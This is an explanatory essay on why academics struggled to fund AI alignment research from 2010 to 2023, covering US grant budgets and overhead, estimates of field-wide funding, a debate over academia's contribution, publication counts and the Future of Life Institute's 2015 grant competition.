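# Why academics found it hard to get grants for AI alignment research, 2010 to 2023

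## What is alignment research, and how does an academic pay for it?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. Between about 2010 and 2023, few funding programmes named alignment as their subject, so a professor who wanted to work on it had few obvious places to send a proposal. Judging the size of that shortage requires knowing what counts as alignment research and how university research groups are funded.

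### Alignment, safety and adjacent work

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of alignment. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, acknowledges this and then lists its own objectives. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to mean creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that most current work concentrates on behaviour.

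"Intended" is ambiguous. An assistant might follow a person's literal instruction, what the person meant by it, the preferences that the person's past choices reveal, or some wider set of human values, and these can differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that a system working much faster than people cannot wait for directions, so it would need to choose well in situations nobody foresaw. Alignment is therefore partly a subject for philosophers, who apply to different funders than computer scientists do.

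A typical alignment project is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Positive AI* (2023) cites as a success of the field. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which is better. The researchers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly.

AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, robustness (whether a system keeps working under strange or hostile conditions) and monitoring. Song and colleagues give the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Such a filter can prevent harm without changing the model, so building one is safety research but not alignment research in the narrow sense.

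Adjacent work is research that may well help alignment, although the people doing it don't present it as alignment research. It can be work on robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), verification (showing that a system meets its specification) or preference learning. For example, a computer vision group might train an image classifier to give the right answer even after an attacker has altered the pixels to fool it, and describe the work as computer vision.

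A grant for that classifier counts as an alignment grant under the definition in *AI Alignment*, which puts robustness first among the objectives of alignment. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the first open call in the area, also listed protection against intentional manipulation among its topics. But the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US government call for safety research, ruled out work on securing systems against adversaries. The same call sought systems that avoid "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the alignment problem, though the programme description never uses the word "alignment".

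The total for "alignment grants" therefore depends on which awards are counted. Universities look reasonably well funded if the total includes every robustness and interpretability award, but that measures money for work that might help with alignment. Counting only proposals described as alignment research shows how much was open to an academic who wanted to name the problem and study it directly, which was very little for most of the period.

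### What the salary covers and what a grant must cover

The figures below are for the United States, and arrangements differ in other countries. US universities commonly guarantee professors nine months of salary a year, and that salary covers research as part of the job. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main source of federal money for academic computer science, regards research as "one of the normal functions of faculty members", according to the policy reproduced in Iowa State University's *Guidelines for Salary of Senior Personnel Charged to NSF Awards* (2023). The NSF generally pays no more than two months of a professor's salary in any year.

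A theorist who works alone can therefore study alignment without a grant, at least from September to May, but a researcher who needs other people's time needs a grant to pay for it.

*What does a research grant pay for?* gives the budgets of three NSF grants that Henley won as a computer science professor at a large state university. The last was for $481,112 over five years. Roughly $233,000 supported one graduate student, and $139,022 went to the university as overhead, the share it takes for buildings and administration. The grants also paid for conference travel and between half a month and a month of Henley's salary each year. A professor with more money than that can buy out of teaching by paying for an adjunct to take over a course.

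Henley budgeted nothing for equipment, because research on software engineering needed only ordinary computers, which NSF expects overhead to cover. But experiments on large AI models need compute, the processing power to train and study the models, and a budget built around one student and two conference trips can cover little of it. Even a sympathetic funder, the Future of Life Institute, set limits. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) allowed computing expenses that a project clearly required but declined to pay for computing facilities.

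Students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate) also carry different risks. If a grant runs out, the department may be able to keep a student on as a teaching assistant. *Funding*, a guide for new professors by a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, warns that postdocs don't have that option.

According to the same guide, a grant on one topic cannot pay for a student working on another unless the two are closely related. A professor with a robustness grant could probably justify using it for an alignment project on robustness, but it would be harder to justify a project on what it means for a machine to defer to human judgement. Two other sources of money have fewer restrictions. Universities give new professors a startup package, usually to spend before the tenure decision, and companies or foundations sometimes make unrestricted gifts, which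 have no deadline and normally no overhead.

Tenure is the permanent post that a US professor wins or loses after several years on probation. *Research*, a chapter in an open-access book, explains that universities use grant money and publications as proxies for research productivity when they decide on promotion and tenure, because both are easy to count. Grants also pay for the students who do most of the daily work behind the publications. A junior professor whose subject attracts no grants therefore risks falling short on both measures, however good the ideas are.

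### From call to award

A funder first publishes a call for proposals, which states the subject, the funding amounts and the rules. The professor who will lead the project, called the principal investigator, writes a proposal and a budget. The university's sponsored research office has to approve both before the university submits them, and may want to see them a week or more before the deadline.

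At the National Science Foundation (NSF), a program officer, who is a scientist or engineer on the agency's staff, sends the proposal to outside reviewers, usually three to ten. They judge its intellectual merit (whether it would advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (whether it would benefit society). The program officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. If the director supports funding the proposal, a separate office checks the finances, and only an officer there can commit the money. NSF tries to tell applicants within six months whether it has recommended their proposals for funding.

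*Funding* puts the usual wait at six to eight months and advises professors to start writing about a year before their money runs out. It gives NSF's acceptance rate as 25% and says that even experienced applicants' proposals often fail a few times before succeeding. Some competitions open only once a year, so two rejections can use up a large part of a junior professor's probationary period.

It also points out that some reviewers will be from outside the topic, and that a reviewer may have a dozen proposals to read in about a month. A researcher in an established area can rely on such readers to accept that the area exists and is worth funding. An alignment researcher applying to a general programme had to argue for both the subject and the project in the same 15 pages. When a funder issues a call that names the subject, applicants don't have to argue for the subject itself, so the lack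 of such calls could matter even where a general programme would in principle have accepted the work.

### What $100,000 buys

US funding rules divide a budget into direct costs, such as salaries and laboratory supplies for one project, and indirect costs, such as utilities, libraries and research administration, which the Congressional Research Service describes as necessary to research but impossible to connect readily to any single project. Indirect costs are the overhead. Funders express it as a percentage added on top of the direct costs, so a 55% rate does not consume 55% of the grant. The sum left for research is the award divided by one plus the rate:

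direct costs = award ÷ (1 + overhead rate)

Each university negotiates a rate with the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* gives a range of 30% to 70% as of January 2026. GAO, the US government's audit office, found average negotiated rates of about 49% to 52% in fiscal year 2007. Azoulay, Gross and Sampat (2025) found an average of 58% across more than 350 institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health. A rate of 55% is therefore a reasonable assumption for a government grant.

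Private funders of alignment research paid far less toward indirect costs. The Future of Life Institute allowed 15%, and Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets a maximum of 10% for universities.

*Student Compensation* (2023), from the computer science department at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, puts the cost of a student research assistant at $65,879 for twelve months in 2023–24, before overhead. That covers stipend, summer pay, health insurance, tuition and fees. At that rate, a $100,000 award divides as follows.

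| Overhead rate | Left for research | Overhead | Student-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90,909 | $9,091 | 1.38 |
| 15% | $86,957 | $13,043 | 1.32 |
| 55% | $64,516 | $35,484 | 0.98 |

The table slightly understates what a government grant buys, because universities generally leave tuition out of the sum on which they charge the federal rate, and UNC Computer Science leaves out fees as well. On that basis, a student-year with 55% overhead costs about $95,000 in total, so $100,000 buys about 1.05 student-years. *Funding* reaches nearly the same result using Texas prices and a 58.5% rate, with $100,000 supporting one student for one year, plus two conference trips.

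These exclusions also explain why headline rates are higher than the share of a grant they take. The Association of American Universities' *Costs University Research Background Brief* (2022) includes a sample grant in which a 50% rate took 28.8% of the total budget. Henley's university charged a 53% rate and received 29% of the last award.

The cost of supporting a student on a grant for a year varies considerably between universities. A commenter on the blog post *Line-item cost of one student-year on a grant?* (2014) had seen figures from $56,000 to about $80,000. The University of Alabama at Birmingham School of Engineering's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) lists $50,588 for a doctoral student in 2026–27.

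None of this funds a whole doctorate, which takes about five student-years. Before inflation, five years at the North Carolina price cost around $379,000 if the funder pays 15% overhead and around $476,000 if it pays 55%. A $100,000 award is enough to start a student on alignment, but the professor has to find funding for the other four years elsewhere.

### The funders, and the main dates

Government agencies are one of three kinds of funder to which academics can apply. Agencies such as NSF run open competitions, rely on peer review and pay the negotiated overhead. Others, including the US defence research agency DARPA, use contracts that require regular reports and deliverables.

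Private foundations choose which purposes to spend their donors' money on. The largest one funding alignment research was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where it estimates they will do the most good.

Companies often give money without a formal competition. *Funding*, whose Texas author received money from Meta, Google, VMware and Toyota, recommends giving talks and getting to know a company's engineers over a long period. Some companies do publish terms for applicants. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* limits overhead for universities to 10%, the same limit as Open Philanthropy's.

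Few grant programmes funded alignment research between 2010 and 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, opened its first call in early 2015. In July it announced about $7 million for 37 winning teams, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), which called the programme the first of its kind. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this, in a grant that Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates to August 2015. The institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) followed in December 2017. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws mainly on the wealth of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, began making grants in 2019. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind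 it went bankrupt. On 27 February 2023 NSF posted its call for safety research, a $20 million partnership with Open Philanthropy.

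## How much money was there, and how much of it reached universities?

In 2014, two organisations did almost all the work described as AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford group that worked mainly on long-term strategy. The other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit outside any university. These figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which Seb Farquhar wrote for a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Academics outside Oxford received almost no money for this work.

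### Yearly totals from 2014 to 2022

Farquhar put spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had a safety programme of some kind. People usually cite Farquhar's count for a 2017 figure of $9 million, but that was an estimate made in February 2017, and Farquhar called the year's data "a very loose guess". The article itself forecast $10.5 million. Its itemised budgets add up to about $9.1 million without the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that trains people in reasoning. A guessed $1 million for that organisation probably explains most of the difference.

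Farquhar counted only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) from machines far more intelligent than people. He excluded groups that studied verification or transparency for other reasons, but included company researchers, at an assumed $300,000 each. Money was dated by when the work happened rather than when a funder announced it. He assumed that the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call spent nothing that year and 37% of their grants in 2016.

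*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the effective altruism movement, estimated 2019 funding at $40 million, about a tenth of what effective altruists gave to all causes. The charity averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 because the foundation often pays for three years or more at once. It then added a guess that smaller donors gave $30 million a year to AI, other long-term causes and movement-building combined, and divided that sum among them by impression. The total covers only people who give as effective altruists, so it excludes government grants and company salaries. Because the 2017 estimate used a different method, part of the fourfold growth since then may come from the change of method.

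In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated spending on reducing risk from AI in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The $40 million figure is so rough that a range is probably more appropriate.

In 2023, Stephen McAleese went through the funders' grant databases one at a time. He counted funding for research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, and excluded work on employment, fairness, privacy and disinformation. His sources included the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many of them to individuals, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

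| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | 2022 |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | February to August 2022 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | 2022 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | 2022 |
| Safety teams at four AI companies | $32 million | per year |
| Academic research on other money | $1 million, or $11 million with the new federal programme | per year; 2023 |
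| Giving What We Can members | $1 million | per year |
| Individual donors | at least $1 million | per year |

The four funds gave about $117 million in 2022, but $32 million of that came from FTX, whose bankruptcy may have stopped some grantees from receiving or keeping the money. Yearly figures also fluctuate because a database records all of a five-year grant in the year it was awarded. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses software to check its claims, a later version of McAleese's count puts Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants at only $46 million.

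The company figure is even less certain. McAleese guessed that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, employed between 25 and 95 safety researchers in total. He multiplied the team sizes by about twice a typical salary, which gave a range of $19 million to $54 million. Even the bottom of that range is many times his usual figure for academic research.

### What the academics received

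In the itemised budgets for 2016, about $2.85 million of the $6.5 million, or 44%, went to universities and academic institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute and a strategy centre attached to it received $1.2 million of this. Thirty other projects shared the remaining $1.65 million, an average of $55,000 each. At the North Carolina rate, supporting a doctoral student for a year costs about $76,000 with 15% overhead, so the average project could not support even one student for a full year.

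Only about $1.2 million of the academic money went to technical research, and the rest paid for strategy, ethics and outreach. Most of that $1.2 million came from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call. Farquhar warned that those grants would end in 2018 and might leave a gap, although the institute had by then announced a second round.

Neither 80,000 Hours nor McAleese reported what share of later totals went to universities. Some large grants did go to them. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. But McAleese named MIRI, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI as typical recipients of Open Philanthropy's safety grants, and none of these is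 a university. The 44% share of 2016 is therefore a poor guide to later years, when philanthropists had many more independent organisations to support.

### A guess of $1 million a year

McAleese's estimate for academia covers only safety research that academics did with money from outside effective altruism, such as a doctorate on a government stipend, so it is narrower than the total universities received. He put it at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The upper figure is about 290 times the lower, and almost all of the gap comes from how safety research is defined.

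The $220,000 estimate covers only academics who belong to effective altruism themselves, and would fund about two doctoral students at government overhead rates. The $64 million estimate adds academics outside the movement whose research contributes to safety, so it presumably includes some of the large groups that work on robustness and interpretability. Both estimates could be right because they cover different sets of academics. For academics who wanted to propose research explicitly on alignment, the money available was much closer to the lower figure.

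McAleese chose $1 million, which he called conservative. The geometric midpoint, a natural centre for a range this wide, is about $3.8 million. He went lower because most of the recognised safety groups at universities already relied on grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funds, which left little to credit to other funders. That reasoning works for groups that call themselves safety groups, but it doesn't cover the rest of computer science. NSF spends about $1 billion a year on the field, and if half of one per cent of that paid for research relevant to alignment, the US figure alone would be $5 million.

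For 2023 McAleese added NSF's new safety programme and got $11 million. The programme was worth $20 million over two years, so he added $10 million to his usual $1 million. But $5 million of the $20 million came from Open Philanthropy, as he noted himself, and his definition excludes effective altruist money. Taking out Open Philanthropy's half-share for the year gives:

$1 million + $10 million − $2.5 million = $8.5 million

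So the academic line is $2.5 million too high. Any sum that includes both the $11 million and Open Philanthropy's full gift counts the same dollars twice. Whether a grand total does this depends on the year in which Open Philanthropy's database records the gift.

Timing matters more than the double count. The call opened in late February and review took about six months, so universities can have spent very little of the money before the year ended. Under Farquhar's rule, which dates money by when the work happens, the 2023 figure for academic research funded by non-philanthropic money would stay close to McAleese's $1 million.

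### Were universities already doing the work?

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, thought all such low numbers left out most of the field. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), he argued that academics in neighbouring fields contributed an amount at least of the same order of magnitude as the whole effective altruist effort.

Leech reasoned that part of the research on today's systems belongs in the total if some of it carries over to much more capable ones. Robustness matters both to a company that wants its product to work and to someone who fears losing control of a powerful system. Transparency had become fashionable in academic machine learning, and 6 of the 11 then-current proposals for aligning advanced AI relied on it. The Stanford Center for AI Safety worked on many such topics without mentioning alignment.

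The calculation starts with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then needed the share of their work that helps with alignment:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and S is the share that tries to make current systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also improves short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps in the long term. The formula simplifies to SL × (C × CS + S), which is the share of research that makes current systems safer, multiplied by the fraction of it that also helps in the long term. Multiplying the result by the number of academics gives a number of people. Leech then cut that number by 80%, assuming that adjacent work is worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at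 alignment. He considered this discount harsh and chose it to make his case harder to prove.

The percentages were guesses, and Leech told readers to put in their own. Publication counts give a rough value for the part in brackets. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. The middle of Leech's range is 93,500 academics, and 2% of that is 1,870. If half of their work carries over to advanced systems, that leaves 935, which is equivalent to 187 dedicated researchers after the 80% discount.

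For the other side of the comparison, Leech cited a review of 2019 safety research that covered about 110 researchers, most of them effective altruists or close to the movement. Perhaps a third of effective altruist safety work took place at universities, and he counted it only on the effective altruist side to avoid counting it twice. With these inputs, the rest of academia supplies 63% of the useful work, and Leech's claim holds. Changing only the discount gives very different answers.

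| Discount on adjacent work | Worth in dedicated researchers | Academia's share of useful work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 842 | 88% |
| 80% | 187 | 63% |
| 95% | 47 | 30% |
| 98% | 19 | 15% |

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied that effective altruists did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, which corresponds to a 95% discount in the table. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought it more likely that the core problems need focused attention and that people trying to do something else seldom help much. He also used Leech's own examples against him. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, including adversarial training and methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, and then two effective altruist results from 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of the nine.

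Another commenter, who signed as Vojta, wondered how much usefulness is lost when someone works on a relevant topic without knowing that AI might threaten human survival. Neither a 10% loss nor a 98% loss would have surprised him, a range that covers the whole table.

Other replies criticized particular fields. A commenter who deployed AI models in hospital radiology clinics judged that over 90% of research on explaining models revealed very little about how they work inside. Another doubted formal verification because nobody yet knew how to write the specification for a system that doesn't manipulate people. A third objected to the reasoning as a whole, arguing that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because thousands of academics study animals.

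Leech conceded that he had counted heads because it was easy, and that weighting by value would be better. He had happened across the nine contributions, and took it as a good sign that someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could find that many. He suspected that the real disagreement was over how far general research skill transfers to alignment, where he had assumed a fairly high figure. He eventually concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

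That seems about half right. Nobody had measured the discount, so the claim that academia matched effective altruism was only a possibility. The weaker claim, that adjacent work helps, has held up better. Leech's examples included academic methods from 2009 and 2014 for training a system on human judgements, which are closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers at AI companies later made that technique work on language models. One of the replies had described the general pattern, in which broad academic work builds up a field but someone still has to work on the problem itself.

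Even on Leech's most favourable assumptions, the money supporting those thousands of academics was for projects on other subjects, so the dispute matters less than it seems for a professor looking for a grant.

### What the publication counts add

Paper counts show who was doing research, but a low count can reflect a lack of funding or of interest. The counts also depend heavily on the definition of safety.

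ETO's measure of safety research is very broad. Its clusters of safety articles include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, data poisoning and explainable models. ETO trained its classifier on labels from simple rules, and accepted a rule if at least 74% of its hits were correct on a test sample, so its results are bound to include false positives. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 by this measure, which is still only about 2% of AI research.

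The newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, suggest that just under 3% of AI research articles were about safety. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of tables, lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly a tenth of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles overall.

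Under narrower definitions, the field was much smaller during the years of the shortage. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put ordinary robustness in a separate category. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290).

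*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a similar count, covering 55,794 papers from the three main machine learning conferences. The share about AI safety rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% of the 2026 papers available at the time. It rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, just after the period when academics complained of having nowhere to apply. Until 2022 the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, which computer scientists could already get funded as security or computer vision research.

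Universities wrote most of this literature. Eight of the ten most prolific producers in ETO's latest tables are universities or academies, with Carnegie Mellon first at 646 articles, while the ten most prolific companies produced at most 1,787 of the roughly 56,000 articles. The gap is narrower where the work is closest to current AI models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares a selected group of leading universities and AI companies, and finds 438 academic papers (63%) and 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. These topics made up a smaller share of the universities' generative AI research (14%) than of the companies' (20%).

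Most of these authors apparently worked without funding from the specialist funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers the full text of roughly 2,300 safety papers, of which 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had some connection with a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The method misses some connections because it checks only part of each paper for a fixed list of names, but such errors are very unlikely to explain so large a fall.

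Leech predicted in 2020 that ordinary academic incentives might eventually produce more safety research than effective altruism did, and by volume they now have. The growth also shows that researchers could do much safety work on general funds once the subject was respectable, which makes it harder to blame the earlier scarcity on money alone. However, research on jailbreaking chatbots depends less on a dedicated funder than research on how an AI system might come to deceive its overseers, because jailbreaking is a security flaw of obvious commercial interest. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 286 concern red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 34 concern scheming and deception.

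### The sums in 2025 and 2026

Safety funding has since exceeded every estimate from the years of the shortage. The 2025 figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of donors compiled by the grant platform Manifund, add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied $409 million. Unadjusted for inflation, the total is about 14 times the 80,000 Hours estimate for 2019 and about 54 times the forecast for 2017.

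Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's figure also includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the total is about $481 million. Like the early philanthropic counts, it includes no company salaries and almost no government money.

Expected funding for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. Of this, $1 billion is Coefficient's budget for catastrophic risks of every kind. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its safety grants by November.

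Manifund gives no figure for the share that goes to universities, but it describes Schmidt Sciences, one of the larger donors, as focused on academic research. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, about as much as Farquhar expected the entire field to spend in 2017.

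## What did the first open call for proposals show in 2015?

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals gives some measure of academics' demand for grants, whereas totals of grants paid show only how little donors gave. The institute published the number of applications, and Open Philanthropy, which added money late in the process, published a frank account of the selection.

### From a conference to a call

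The programme grew out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and kept the media out so that people could speak candidly. Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

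Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had attended the conference. According to Kumar, he said that seeing so many leading researchers call AI safety important had moved him to give. On 15 January, CSER (2015), an existential-risk research centre in Cambridge that Musk advised, announced that he would provide $10 million, mostly for technical AI research.

The institute offered about $6 million of this in its first call. It planned project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million for research on AI policy. It expected to spend only about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but accepted work on present-day problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term ones.

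The Future of Life Institute also told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for NSF, DARPA or company funding, and vice versa. So the programme's organisers already believed that mainstream funders would reject this research.

The first stage of the application was easy. Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV. They didn't need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to attract people from other areas. Those who passed the first review had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, which outside experts and then a panel would judge.

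### 300 applications and 37 awards

About 300 applications arrived, asking for about $100 million in total, according to *AI grant results* (2015) by Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, which gives two success rates:

37 ÷ 300 = about 12% of applications

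$7 million ÷ $100 million = 7% of the money requested

The institute's later accounts give the total as $6.5 million, which would lower the second figure slightly.

For comparison, the National Science Foundation's *FY 2015 Report on the NSF's Merit Review Process* (2016) gives a success rate of 21% for research proposals in computer science. Including other kinds of proposal, such as those for workshops, raises it to 23%.

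| Competition | Proposals | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, first-round summaries | about 300 | 37 | 12% |
| Future of Life Institute, invited full proposals | about 75 | 37 | about 49% |
| NSF computer science, research proposals | 7,621 | 1,589 | 21% |

An applicant to the institute was therefore a little over half as likely to get a grant as a computer scientist applying to NSF. But the comparison is a bit unfair to the institute, because NSF applicants usually write the whole proposal before anyone reviews it, while the institute's one-page summary takes an afternoon. Applicants who went on to write 15 pages for the institute had about an even chance of getting a grant.

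To match NSF's 21%, the institute would have needed to fund 63 projects, 26 more than it did. At the size of its other grants, the extra grants would have cost roughly $4 million to $5 million. The institute was holding about $4 million of Musk's donation for later rounds, which would nearly have covered them.

The share of requested money that was awarded was lower than the share of applications funded because the awards were small. The average applicant asked for about $333,000. One centre at Oxford received $1.5 million, and four grants for conferences and education came to about $449,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The remaining 32 projects received about $160,000 each.

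Funders in other fields also turn away good proposals. In fiscal 2015, NSF declined $3.99 billion worth of proposals, across all sciences, that its reviewers had rated very good or better. But NSF applicants could try again. They submitted an average of 2.4 research proposals before winning an award, and about 37% of those who applied over a three-year period won at least one. An academic the Future of Life Institute rejected in July 2015 had to wait until December 2017 for its next call.

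The National Science Foundation expected to spend $100 million a year on 150 to 200 awards through the programme that included its main AI competition, Robust Intelligence. The awards would average at least $500,000 each, and the yearly total equalled what all 300 applicants to the institute had requested together.

### How good were the proposals?

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes Open Philanthropy's decision to give the institute $1,186,000. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published the account because it was then running Open Philanthropy jointly with the foundation Good Ventures. Howie Lempel, a program officer, and Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who now heads the AI company Anthropic, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told the institute to expect at least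 $1 million more. After the panel met in late June, they set the grant at an amount that would fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

About eight of the 37 winners were below the funding cutoff before this money arrived. Without it, the institute might have funded 29 projects, or just under 10% of applications, although it could also have funded some of the eight by making other grants smaller.

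However, Open Philanthropy had some doubts about the depth of the field. The institute had polled its reviewers and given Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals themselves and thought they were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They noted that the institute had a reason to present the applications favourably because it was asking Open Philanthropy for money.

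The $100 million includes weak proposals, as well as law, economics and outreach, so it is a poor estimate of how much excellent research was waiting for a funder. But the money did run out before all the good proposals were funded. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews first-year reports from the eight projects that had been below the funding cutoff. Six appeared to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Grantees wrote these reports about their own work, so they only moderately support the view that another million dollars would have bought useful research.

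The first review was also rather noisy. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have been dropped. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. If Open Philanthropy was right, more than a tenth of the winners depended on one adviser disagreeing with the first review.

### Obstacles for applicants

Some applicants couldn't tell what kinds of research were eligible. Some confusion was unavoidable with a subject this new, and the call covered everything from software verification to the ethics of driverless cars. Others didn't know whether or when to negotiate the 15% cap on overhead with their universities.

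Budgets caused more trouble. After the first round, the institute emailed the finalists, urging them to ask for less. It expected $250,000 projects to be funded much more often than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects much more often still. It argued, correctly, that low overhead made its money go further. A $250,000 grant with 15% overhead leaves about $217,000 for research, and a university charging 55% would need a grant of about $337,000 to provide the same amount.

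But many of the three-year projects ended up with around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. It said it was surprised by this.

Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the sums looked small for the length of proposal required. They stayed in, but other applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy did not get to ask them why. It suspected that the tight budget had contributed, and that the withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Researchers in that area may also have had better offers. Google and Baidu were already spending heavily on AI, and Daniel Dewey, who helped run the grants programme, said in *Why Elon Musk is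 donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) that much of this research went into improving performance.

Musk's donation also came with the condition that the institute spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted equal yearly payments starting at once, so funding short projects would leave money unused in later years. If one-year projects took $500,000 of the first year's money, three-year projects could take only $1.5 million a year, leaving $500,000 unused in each of the two later years. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such condition and could pay for the short projects. Lempel also helped design the final budgets for a number of grants, and thought that about ten projects would have lost something without this.

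Even a three-year award came as three one-year grants. The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* said that a committee would review each project annually and would probably end some of them. A professor can't easily promise a doctoral student three years of support on those terms. Open Philanthropy concluded from grantees' feedback that true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan, hire and get approval from universities.

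These problems arose because a volunteer-run funder was using a new donor's money on a tight schedule. They could have arisen even if everyone involved considered alignment a serious subject. Open Philanthropy decided to have academics from the field check the application process in future competitions before applicants saw it.

### Three of the projects

Owain Evans at Oxford studied how an AI system could learn what people want by observing their choices. Existing methods assumed that people always take the best available action, so a system using them would infer that someone who keeps postponing a medical check-up doesn't want one. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for procrastination and impulsive choices, and planned to compare the preferences they inferred with those people stated themselves.

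Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University worked on what he called "unknown unknowns", features of the world that a system's designers hadn't anticipated. He wanted a system to detect when its surroundings had changed unexpectedly and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. It would first rule out unsafe actions, then choose the most useful of the rest. This was robustness research. Dietterich was president of the main American association for AI, so he had little need for an outside funder to give him credibility.

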